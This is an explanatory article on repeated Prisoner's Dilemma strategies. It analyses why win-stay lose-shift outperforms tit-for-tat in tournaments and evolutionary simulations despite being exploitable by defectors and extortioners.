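# Why win-stay lose-shift does well in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments although it can be exploited

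## The game, the two rules and the question

Win-stay lose-shift is a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the same two players choose at the same time, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. A player using it repeats the last move if that move scored well and changes it if it scored badly. Researchers have mostly studied it alongside tit-for-tat, the better-known rule of copying the opponent's last move. An opponent who always defects beats win-stay lose-shift badly, yet it has displaced tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations and finished respectably in some computer tournaments.

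### One round and many

The name of the game comes from a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately, each of whom can stay silent or betray the other. Two firms setting prices, or two rival states setting their arms budgets, can face the same choice. In points it looks like this:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
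| **You defect** | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call 5, 3, 1 and 0 the "conventional" values. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less on average (2.5 points a round) than two who always cooperate (3 points).

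If the players meet only once, defecting is the better move. Against a cooperator it earns 5 instead of 3, and against a defector 1 instead of 0. The opponent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Repetition can change this, because a defection now can bring a defection in return, but it doesn't always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard argument that players will defect throughout a match of known length. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. The round before then has no influence on the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people in long matches of fixed length don't play this way, except in the final few rounds.

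The argument also depends on both players knowing which round is the last. Suppose instead that after every round the match continues with probability *w*, and that the opponent cooperates until you defect once and never again afterwards. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points in each of an expected 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, a total of 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting in the first round earns 5 points then and at most 1 in each later round, an expected total of at most 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation therefore earns more when *w* is above one half. Against tit-for-tat the threshold rises to two thirds, because a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn.

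### Strategies as four numbers

Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift need to remember only the previous round. For each player, that round had one of four outcomes: both cooperated, only the player cooperated, only the opponent cooperated, or both defected. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating next, one for each outcome in that order. Written as these four probabilities, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). Both normally open by cooperating.

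The second list follows from the rule's name if 5 and 3 count as wins and 1 and 0 as losses. A player who cooperated and got 3, or defected and got 5, stays with the same move. A player who cooperated and got 0 shifts to defection, and one who defected and got 1 shifts to cooperation. So the rule cooperates exactly when both players made the same move last time.

Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift make the same move after the player has cooperated and opposite moves after the player has defected, so any difference in their results comes from what they do after defecting. After defecting on a cooperator, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation, whereas win-stay lose-shift defects again. After mutual defection, tit-for-tat defects again, but win-stay lose-shift tries cooperation.

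A handful of other strategies turn up as opponents in nearly every study, and most have entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*:

| Strategy | Four numbers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperates whatever happens |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defects whatever happens |
| Random | (½, ½, ½, ½) | Tosses a coin every round |
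| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperates until the first defection, then defects for good |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, ⅓, 1, ⅓) | Plays tit-for-tat but forgives a defection one time in three |

Sources give different forgiveness rates for generous tit-for-tat. The rate is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With the conventional payoffs these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the rate is 1/3. The encyclopedia's main article gives 25% for these payoffs, which does not fit its own formula. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists the strategy at 0.33.

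Here are the first ten rounds of each rule against an opponent who always defects (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat plays | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | |
| Tit-for-tat earns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **9** |
| Its opponent earns | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **14** |
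| Win-stay lose-shift plays | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | |
| Win-stay lose-shift earns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **5** |
| Its opponent earns | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | **30** |

Tit-for-tat loses 5 points in the first round and nothing after that. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates every second round for as long as the match lasts, because each mutual defection counts as a loss and sends it back to cooperation. The defector averages 3 points a round, which is just what it would have earned by cooperating with a cooperator, so it has no reason to change its ways. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) calls this the main weakness of the rule and proposes a repair: after mutual defection, cooperate only with some probability below 1. The repair cuts the losses to a defector, but two players who both use it may take longer to get back to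 cooperation after a quarrel. (How an opponent can outscore the rule in general is a matter of a short formula, which comes next.)

### Points, not matches won

A score of 5 against 30 looks like a disqualification. Whether it is one depends on how a tournament counts.

Most later contests are modeled on the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented it as a "primer" on playing the game well. Fourteen entrants, most of them experts in game theory, sent in programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. In a round robin, every program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Two programs that cooperated throughout a match would get 600 points each, and two that defected throughout would get 200 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points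 over all matches, with no bonus for winning a match.

Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had entered, came first with an average of 504 points a match, although it didn't outscore a single opponent. It can't, because it defects only after the opponent has defected, and so never collects the 5-point payoff more often than the opponent does. Figures reprinted by Amnon Rapoport (a different person) and colleagues show that Scott Feld's program outscored its opponent in twelve matches, more than any other entrant, but finished eleventh with an average of 328. Feld's program won matches in which both sides scored low, while tit-for-tat drew or narrowly lost matches in which both sides scored high.

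The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a strategy that is never the first to defect. Nice programs cooperate with each other more or less to the end, so these eight scored about the same against one another. Their ranking depended largely on how they scored against two lower-ranked programs, Downing's and Graaskamp's.

Win-stay lose-shift is also nice, so it would have scored about the same as tit-for-tat against those eight. Its weakness would have lowered its score only against other strategies. Over 200 rounds with an always-defector, tit-for-tat earns 199 points and win-stay lose-shift earns 100. Averaged over fifteen matches, one such opponent puts win-stay lose-shift 6.6 points behind tit-for-tat. The top eight in Axelrod's tournament averaged between 472 and 504 points, so one always-defector in a field of that size would make win-stay lose-shift drop a few places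 at most. Five would lower its average by 33 points, more than the gap between first and eighth.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, which tit-for-tat also won. The 62 entrants could study the results of the first tournament before designing their programs, and the random program brought the field to 63. The players no longer knew how long a match would last. Axelrod set the chance of the match ending at 0.00346 after each move, so *w* was above 0.996, far above the level at which retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile. He drew five match lengths in advance from that distribution.

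Tit-for-tat was the most likely winner of Axelrod's tournament, but not a certain one. Knight and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 strategies to run on modern machines and replayed the tournament 25,000 times, since some programs move partly at random. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. On average the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, probably because many entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first success and built something similar, or something that would cooperate with it.

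The format of a tournament also affects which program wins. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament, divided its fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and had the three group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these two-stage contests, while the program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, which had come second in the original tournament, won 30%. This is a reason to be careful with any single ranking, including those in which win-stay lose-shift does well.

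Win-stay lose-shift almost certainly did not take part in the second tournament. The surviving archive contains a routine for it called KPAVLOVC, but *Overview of past Tournaments*, in the documentation of the open-source strategy library Axelrod-Python, lists its author as unknown. The file is also not one of the 62 programs numbered K31R to K92R, which are as many as there were entrants, so somebody most likely added it later.

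### Simpleton, Pavlov, win-stay lose-shift

The idea behind the rule is older than game theory. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how animals repeat actions that were rewarded and drop those that were not. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in their 1965 book on the game. They called the rule Simpleton, and the online game The Evolution of Trust still uses that name. *The Pavlov Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes discovering the rule there and being surprised at how well it did.

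David and Vivian Kraines introduced the name Pavlov in 1989, after the Russian physiologist who studied conditioned reflexes. *Asymetric Pavlovian Populations* explains the choice by the rule's "almost reflex-like response to the payoff". Their Pavlov, however, is a whole family of strategies. Kraines and Kraines (1993), in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, describe players who adapt "by positive and negative conditioning, much as many animals do". Each player cooperates with a certain probability, which rises or falls in steps of 1/*n* depending on the last payoff. With a large *n* a habit takes many rounds to change, but with *n* = 1 a single result is enough, and the player follows win-stay lose-shift exactly. A result about "Pavlov" in the older literature may therefore concern one of the slow learners. Kraines and Kraines (1995), in *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in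 a Competitive Environment with Noise*, treat the immediate learner as one member of the family and acknowledge that some opponents can exploit Pavlov strategies to some extent.

The rule became widely known when Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), on evolutionary simulations in which it did unexpectedly well. They credited two advantages over tit-for-tat: it can correct occasional mistakes, and it exploits opponents who cooperate unconditionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts more emphasis on the mix of opponents, and judges that the rule does well in fields like Axelrod's but poorly among many unconditional defectors or random players. Where people play short matches against each other, luck could also explain a good result. These explanations are compatible, but they predict success under different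 conditions. None of them changes the result of the ten rounds above, so the question is how a rule that loses 30 to 5 to an unconditional defector can do well in tournaments.

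## How an opponent can outscore win-stay lose-shift

The ten rounds against an unconditional defector are the extreme case of a general result that the physicist Robert Young worked out in *Generalized Press-Dyson Analysis* (2018). His *Reciprocal and Extortive Strategies* (2019) gives the long-run scores of win-stay lose-shift against every memory-one opponent. Two of the opponent's four cooperation probabilities determine which player scores higher.

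### Where the rounds go

Call the opponent's four numbers q1, q2, q3 and q4, in the usual order but seen from its own side: q2 applies after a round in which the opponent alone cooperated, and q3 after one in which it alone defected. Tit-for-tat, for instance, has q2 = 0 and q3 = 1. The match then moves between four outcomes:

| Last round | Win-stay lose-shift now | Opponent now cooperates with probability | Next round |
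|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperates | q1 | both cooperate, or only the rule does |
| Only the rule cooperated | defects | q3 | only the opponent cooperates, or both defect |
| Only the opponent cooperated | defects | q2 | only the opponent cooperates, or both defect |
| Both defected | cooperates | q4 | both cooperate, or only the rule does |

Over a long match, each outcome takes up a steady share of the rounds. These shares are v1, v2, v3 and v4, in the order of the table. For a share to stay steady, the match must enter that outcome as often as it leaves it.

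The match leaves mutual cooperation with probability 1 − q1, when the opponent defects, and returns to it only from mutual defection, with probability q4, so (1 − q1)v1 = q4v4. Similarly, the match leaves the third outcome, in which only the opponent cooperates, with probability 1 − q2, and enters it from the second outcome with probability q3, so (1 − q2)v3 = q3v2.

The remaining equation is v2 = v4. Win-stay lose-shift switches from cooperating to defecting only after a round in which it alone cooperated, and switches back only after mutual defection. The numbers of switches in the two directions differ by at most one, so the two kinds of round are equally frequent in the long run. This follows from a theorem in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) that goes back to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, and it holds against any opponent, including one with a long memory.

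It helps to name two ratios, m = q4/(1 − q1) and k = q3/(1 − q2). The four shares then stand in the proportion m : 1 : k : 1. Multiplying by the payoffs and dividing by the total gives the average scores per round:

- win-stay lose-shift: (3m + 5k + 1)/(m + k + 2)
- its opponent: (3m + 6)/(m + k + 2)

Young gets the same proportions from a determinant. Win-stay lose-shift's score minus its opponent's is 5(k − 1)/(m + k + 2), which is positive when k > 1. That happens when q3 > 1 − q2, or equivalently q2 + q3 > 1. Win-stay lose-shift therefore outscores its opponent when q2 + q3 is above 1, ties when it equals 1, and scores less when it is below 1.

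When the opponent defects while the rule cooperates, the opponent goes 5 points ahead. The rule then defects, and it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates, because each such round earns the rule 5 points and counts as a win. Each of these rounds also reduces the opponent's lead by 5 points. The ratio k is the average number of these rounds for each time the opponent defects while the rule cooperates, so the opponent stays ahead only if k is less than 1.

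The other two numbers, q1 and q4, don't affect who wins. They only affect how often the players cooperate with each other, and so how big the margin is. Young found this surprising because most strategies designed to beat their opponents must always defect after mutual defection (q4 = 0), but a strategy can beat win-stay lose-shift without doing so.

Considering only opponents that remember one round is less restrictive than it seems. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) summarizes a result by the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson. Against a player with one round of memory, any opponent with a longer, finite memory produces the same long-run averages as some memory-one opponent. The four numbers that describe a memory-one opponent can therefore stand in for a more complicated program, though one may have to watch that program play win-stay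 lose-shift to find them.

The formula does not apply when q1 = 1, because the opponent then never breaks off mutual cooperation. Once the match reaches mutual cooperation, both players score 3 points a round, whatever q2 and q3 are. Grim has q2 + q3 = 0, so by the formula it ought to beat win-stay lose-shift soundly, but both open by cooperating and continue to do so. One mistaken defection would turn grim into an unconditional defector and lead to the 30 to 5 result. The other special case is an opponent that has q2 = 1 but sometimes defects after mutual cooperation. Once win-stay lose-shift starts to exploit this opponent, it never stops cooperating, so win-stay lose-shift ends up with 5 points a round and the opponent with 0.

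### Four opponents

| Opponent | Four numbers | q2 + q3 | Rule earns | Opponent earns | Tit-for-tat would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Extortionate | (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) | 5/6 | 1.625 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Random | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Cooperates 95% of the time | (0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95) | 1.9 | 3.83 | 1.58 | 2.95 |

For the unconditional defector, m and k are both 0, which gives the same alternation as in the ten rounds. A random player has m = k = 1, so all four outcomes are equally common and each side averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

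The last opponent in the table is Young's example of a player who means to cooperate every time but makes mistakes. After the first mistake, win-stay lose-shift starts defecting, and it rarely stops because the opponent keeps cooperating. Win-stay lose-shift therefore earns 5 points in nearly half the rounds. Tit-for-tat answers each mistake with a single defection, so it averages a little under 3 points per round.

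*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player does. The extortionate strategy in the table forces its surplus, meaning its score above the 1 point for mutual defection, to be exactly twice the opponent's.

Against win-stay lose-shift, the extortioner has m = 0 and k = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The shares are therefore 0, 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The rule earns 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/8 = 1.625 points a round, and the extortioner earns 5 × 3/8 + 1 × 3/8 = 2.25. Their surpluses are 0.625 and 1.25, so the extortioner's is twice the rule's, as intended. Shulman gives a different recipe, which produces (7/9, 0, 2/3, 0) for a factor of two. It also has k = 2/3 and leads to the same two scores.

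Tit-for-tat doesn't lose to this opponent, but it scores less against it than win-stay lose-shift does. Tit-for-tat's long-run score always equals its opponent's, and this opponent's surplus is twice the other player's, so both surpluses must be zero and each player ends up with 1 point a round. If both open by cooperating, they fall into permanent mutual defection after about 13 rounds on average. Over 200 rounds against this opponent, tit-for-tat would collect about 223 points and win-stay lose-shift about 336.

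An unconditional cooperator would do better than either. It would earn 2.25 points a round, and the extortioner would earn 3.5. If the extortioner's surplus is always twice yours, it beats you by an amount equal to your surplus, so you lose by more when you earn more.

### Does exploiting the rule pay?

An opponent can outscore win-stay lose-shift. The equation v2 = v4 quickly shows whether a player who cares only about points has any reason to do so.

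An opponent of win-stay lose-shift earns 3 points in a round of mutual cooperation, 5 when it exploits the rule, 1 in mutual defection, and 0 when it cooperates and the rule defects. Rounds of exploitation and mutual defection are equally common, so together they average 3 points. The opponent's long-run score is therefore 3(1 − v3), where v3 is the share of rounds in which it cooperates and the rule defects, so no opponent can average more than 3. An opponent that always defects averages exactly 3, as does one that always cooperates. The extortioner cooperates with a defecting player in a quarter of its rounds, so it averages 0.75 points a round less than either.

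An opponent's highest possible long-run average against win-stay lose-shift is R or (T + P)/2, whichever is larger. Cooperating is therefore the best reply if T + P is less than 2R, and always defecting is if it is more. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both average 3. Lowering T from 5 to 4 cuts the defector's average to 2.5, which makes cooperating better, while raising T to 5.5 increases it to 3.25, which makes defecting better.

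Akin calls a strategy that cooperates with cooperators "of Nash type" if no opponent can average more than R against it, and "good" if, in addition, an opponent can average R only if the strategy does too. At the conventional payoffs, tit-for-tat is good, but win-stay lose-shift is only of Nash type, because an opponent that always defects averages R (3 points) against it while holding it to 0.5.

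These comparisons use average payoffs over an endless match, where always defecting ties with cooperating. If later rounds count for less than earlier ones, always defecting can score more, because the defector gets its 5 before its 1.

Suppose again that the match continues with probability *w* after each round (the sums are the same if *w* is instead the weight a player gives the next round relative to the current one). *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) develops a general method for finding best replies to memory-one strategies, but one can find the best reply to win-stay lose-shift by hand. For the opponent, the rule is always in one of two states, about to cooperate or about to defect.

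If the rule is about to defect, the opponent should defect too. That earns P instead of S, and it also returns the rule to cooperation, whereas cooperating would keep it defecting. If the rule is about to cooperate, the opponent can cooperate, collect R and find the rule cooperating again in the next round. Or it can defect, collect T, defect once more for P, and find the rule ready to cooperate two rounds later. The two options bring the opponent to the same place after two rounds, so it only has to compare R + *w*R with T + *w*P. Defecting pays if

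T − R > *w*(R − P), that is, if *w* < (T − R)/(R − P).

An opponent faces the same choice every time win-stay lose-shift is about to cooperate, so one that gains by defecting once gains most by always defecting. The best reply is therefore either to always cooperate or to always defect.

With the conventional payoffs, (T − R)/(R − P) is 2/2 = 1. Any match that can end has *w* below 1, so defecting against win-stay lose-shift always scores more than cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is the better choice once *w* exceeds two thirds. When an opponent defects, win-stay lose-shift cooperates again after a single round of mutual defection. An opponent gives up more points to restore cooperation with tit-for-tat, because it has to cooperate once while tit-for-tat defects, and score 0.

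The gain is small, though. Against win-stay lose-shift, an opponent that always defects scores the same as a cooperator would in a match with an even number of rounds, and 2 points more in a match with an odd number. Its expected gain over a whole match is 2/(1 + *w*) points, which is between 1 and 2. In Axelrod's second tournament, where *w* was 0.99654 and the expected length of a match was 289 rounds, this is about 1 point on a total of about 867. The same defection cuts win-stay lose-shift's expected total from 867 to 144. An opponent that adapts to raise its own score would therefore have little incentive to always defect, despite the large loss it would cause.

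Mistakes also favour defection. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated long-run payoffs when each player makes the wrong move with a small probability *e*. At the conventional payoffs, their formulas give an always-defector about 3 − 1.5*e* against win-stay lose-shift, while another win-stay lose-shift player would get 3 − 5*e*. With a 1% chance of a mistake, that is 2.985 against 2.95. They note that some authors call the rule "perfect tit-for-tat" because, for typical payoffs, two players who both follow it never have a reason to depart from it, even after a mistake. The conventional payoffs, which are the most widely used in the literature, are an exception.

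Many biologists prefer a version of the game with only two numbers, *b* and *c*. A cooperator loses *c* points and the other player gains *b* points, where *b* is larger than *c*. Then T = *b*, R = *b* − *c*, P = 0 and S = −*c*. The conventional payoffs do not fit this form because it requires T + S to equal R + P, and their sums are 5 and 4.

Against win-stay lose-shift, an always-defector now receives the benefit every second round and averages *b*/2, while the rule pays the cost every second round and averages −*c*/2. Imhof and colleagues use exactly these payoffs. Cooperating throughout brings *b* − *c*. In the long run cooperation is therefore the best reply when *b* − *c* > *b*/2, or *b* > 2*c*. If later rounds count for less, the condition T − R > *w*(R − P) turns into *c* > *w*(*b* − *c*), so that defecting pays whenever

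*w* < *c*/(*b* − *c*).

If the benefit is three times the cost, cooperation is the best reply to win-stay lose-shift when *w*, the probability of another round, is above one half. Against tit-for-tat in the same game, the threshold is *c*/*b*, or one third. Win-stay lose-shift always needs a longer expected match than tit-for-tat to make cooperation the opponent's best reply, and if the benefit is less than twice the cost, no match is long enough.

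The repaired rule from *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* cooperates after mutual defection only with some probability *g*, which changes this calculation. In the long run, the repaired rule is good by Akin's conditions if *g* is below (R − P)/(T − R), which is 1 at the conventional payoffs. With *g* = 0.9, an always-defector averages 2.89 instead of 3 and would do better to cooperate. In matches that may end, *g* has to be a little lower. Comparing the opponent's two options again gives the condition *g* ≤ 2 − 1/*w*, so for *w* = 0.9 the rule can cooperate after mutual defection in up to about 89% of cases. The repair removes the opponent's incentive to defect, but an opponent that defected regardless would still hold the repaired rule to a low score.

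### Winning matches and collecting points

Young asked why win-stay lose-shift does well in tournaments when so many opponents could exploit it. Martin Nowak, who co-authored the 1993 simulations, had called it the game's current "world champion". Young reasons that the strategy outscores an opponent only when that opponent's q2 + q3 exceeds 1, so he attributes a good record to the opponents it faced. One possibility he raises is that tournament players are more likely to choose strategies with a sum above 1 than below it.

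One can test this by adding up q2 and q3 for the programs in an actual tournament, or by measuring how often people cooperate after each kind of round. But as an explanation it has two problems, whatever the results of those tests.

Young's condition has an exception for q1 = 1. Without noise, a nice opponent's q2 and q3 never come into play, so in Axelrod's first tournament the condition could have mattered against only seven of the fifteen programs. With noise it matters in more matches, because every run of mutual cooperation eventually breaks down. But win-stay lose-shift then makes mistakes too, and Young's formula assumes that it makes none.

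The more serious difficulty is that the condition concerns the margin between two players' scores, whereas tournaments like Axelrod's rank players by total points. Shulman raises this objection to the excitement over Press and Dyson's strategies, which some commentators took as proof that selfishness had beaten tit-for-tat. He points out that extortionate strategies would "beat" tit-for-tat only in a contest that counted victories. In a tournament run by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, the extortioner that takes a double share came second in matches won but second to last in points.

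Win-stay lose-shift and the extortioner are a good illustration, since the extortioner wins every long match between them. Two players of win-stay lose-shift earn 3 points a round each, and two extortioners hold each other down to 1. Put these together with the scores from their own match:

| | Against win-stay lose-shift | Against the extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| **Win-stay lose-shift earns** | 3 | 1.625 |
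| **The extortioner earns** | 2.25 | 1 |

Win-stay lose-shift earns more against each opponent it meets than the extortioner would against the same opponent. In a group of four or more where everyone plays everyone else, win-stay lose-shift players score higher on average than extortioners, whatever the mix of the two. In a group of two, the extortioner wins by 2.25 to 1.625 because neither player has anyone else to earn points from.

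Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found the same dependence on the number of players when they let strategies compete and spread in the benefit-and-cost game. Extortioners persisted only in very small populations, where outscoring a neighbor matters more than getting a high score. In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift took over. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise report that extortion does very well head to head but poorly in large evolving populations, although the strategies that replaced it in their model were generous ones, which forgive defection.

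Young's idea still holds for one class of opponents, those who ignore what has happened and cooperate with a fixed probability *p*. To do well in a tournament, win-stay lose-shift must collect more points than competitors such as tit-for-tat do against the same field. Young's formulas give win-stay lose-shift 0.5 + 3.5*p* points a round against these opponents and tit-for-tat 1 + 3*p* − *p*². The difference is (*p* − 1/2)(*p* + 1), which is positive when *p* is above one half. Since q2 + q3 is 2*p* for these opponents, win-stay lose-shift earns more than tit-for-tat exactly when it outscores the opponent.

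When opponents react to the previous round, win-stay lose-shift can lose to an opponent and still earn more against it than tit-for-tat does, or beat an opponent and earn less. The extortioner, whose q2 + q3 is 5/6, outscores win-stay lose-shift, which still earns 1.625 points against it to tit-for-tat's 1. The reverse happens against an opponent with the numbers (0, 0.2, 1, 1), whose q2 + q3 is 1.2. This opponent defects after mutual cooperation, always cooperates after it has defected, and usually defects after its cooperation is not returned. Win-stay lose-shift beats it by 2.41 to 2.12, but tit-for-tat earns more by tying with it at 2.55 each. Few people would enter such an odd strategy in a tournament, but it shows that a field can tend toward q2 + q3 > 1 without favoring win-stay lose-shift over tit-for-tat. Predicting the ranking requires all four numbers for each opponent and the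 other entrants' scores against the same programs.

Young also allows that tournaments may not meet the conditions of his analysis. His scores are averages over endless matches, and he leaves out chance fluctuations, which may considerably affect the results when people play a limited number of rounds.

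## The 1993 simulations in which win-stay lose-shift replaced tit-for-tat

An evolutionary simulation counts points, as Axelrod's tournaments did, but the points also determine each strategy's share of a large population. A strategy's share in the next generation is its present share times its average score, divided by the population's average score. A strategy with a 10% share that scores 3 points a round, where the average is 2.5, grows to 12%. Low scorers disappear, so a strategy that lasts must do well against other successful strategies, including copies of itself.

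### Forty runs

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund began in 1992 by simulating strategies that look only at the opponent's last move. Brembs (1996) describes one of these simulations in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of the field. Ninety-nine random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat started with equal shares of the population. Strategies close to always defecting did well at first because there were many forgiving players to exploit. When those ran out, the defectors mostly met each other, and the strategy close to tit-for-tat overtook them. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced it, and the evolution stopped.

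Win-stay lose-shift could not appear in that simulation because it depends on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's. The 1993 simulations allowed any memory-one strategy, which is defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each run began with a population playing at random, (½, ½, ½, ½). About once every 100 generations, a small amount of a new strategy with four randomly chosen probabilities entered the population, and any strategy whose share fell below 0.001 dropped out. Each of the forty runs lasted ten million generations and tried about 100,000 new strategies.

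The simulations excluded strategies that never make a mistake. In the run that Brembs describes, the probability of cooperating was never above 0.999 or below 0.001, so even the strictest strategy played the wrong move about once in a thousand rounds. Matches were long enough that the opening move did not matter.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90% of the runs ended in steady mutual cooperation. Strategies close to (1, 0, 0, 1) prevailed in 91.7% of these cooperative runs, and tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat in about 8.3%. With forty runs, that is 36 cooperative endings, 33 with something like win-stay lose-shift and 3 with a relative of tit-for-tat. Brembs's figure of "more than 80%" for all runs is consistent with this, since 33 out of 40 is 82.5%. Because there were only forty runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is wide, from about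 68% to 91%, but the lead over tit-for-tat is far too large to be luck.

In the run that Brembs describes, a strategy close to always defecting took over after some violent early swings. Around generation 92,000, a relative of tit-for-tat displaced it and soon gave way to generous tit-for-tat. Increasingly forgiving strategies then drifted into the population until defectors could invade again, and a strategy close to grim prevailed. Tit-for-tat ended this second period of defection too, but this time it gave way to (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946), a strategy close to win-stay lose-shift that lasted until the end of the run.

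The last of those four numbers matters because, at the conventional payoffs, mistakes make always defecting a slightly better reply to win-stay lose-shift than playing the same rule. With one mistake in a thousand moves, a player who always defects averages 2.9985 points a round against the pure rule, while two players of the pure rule get 2.995 each. The strategy that won this run cooperates after mutual defection only 94.6% of the time, which cuts the defector's average to about 2.94 and still gives two players of the winning strategy about 2.99 each. The winner was therefore a slightly stricter version of win-stay lose-shift, and *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* later proposed the same kind of change.

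### Recovering from a mistake

Nowak and Sigmund claimed that the rule has two advantages, correcting mistakes and exploiting unconditional cooperators, and both show up in a few rounds of play. In each pair below, both players cooperate until the first defects by mistake in round 2 (marked with an asterisk).

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average per round afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
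| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D* | D | C | C | C | C | C | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | 3 |
| | | | | | | | | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D* | C | D | C | D | C | D | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | 2.5 |
| | | | | | | | | | |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D* | D | C | D | D | C | D | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | 2 |
| | | | | | | | | | |
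| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D* | D | D | D | D | D | D | 5 |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | 0 |

When both players use win-stay lose-shift and one defects by mistake, that player gets 5 points and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating two rounds after the mistake. The player who made the mistake loses nothing, because 5 + 1 is the same as 3 + 3. The other player gets 0 + 1 and is 5 points worse off.

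Two tit-for-tat players copy the mistake back and forth, so each defects in every second round and they average 2.5 points. Another mistake can end this pattern, but it may lead to mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. Over a very long match, all four outcomes are equally common. Player A's move in one round becomes B's move in the next and A's again in the one after, so two chains of copied moves run through the match. A mistake switches a chain from cooperation to defection or back, so each chain consists of defections half the time. The average is 2.25 points a round, the same as for two players who toss coins. Imhof and colleagues give this as a general result, which holds however rare mistakes are if the match is long enough.

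The 1993 simulations scored strategies on their long-run averages, so even very rare mistakes did their full damage to tit-for-tat. Shorter matches would often have hidden this effect. If each player makes one mistake in a thousand moves, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average, and two thirds of pairs would get through a 200-round match like those in Axelrod's first tournament without one.

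After a mistake, win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat fall into a three-round cycle that repeats until another mistake occurs. Win-stay lose-shift gets 5, 1 and 0 points, and tit-for-tat gets 0, 1 and 5. Each averages 2 points a round, less than two tit-for-tat players get while they alternate. Only one later mistake in three leads back to cooperation. In the long run the pair cooperates in a quarter of all rounds and spends the rest in the cycle, so each averages ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 2 = 2.25 points a round. Win-stay lose-shift scores no more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat does, and it can replace tit-for-tat only because its own players do so well with each other.

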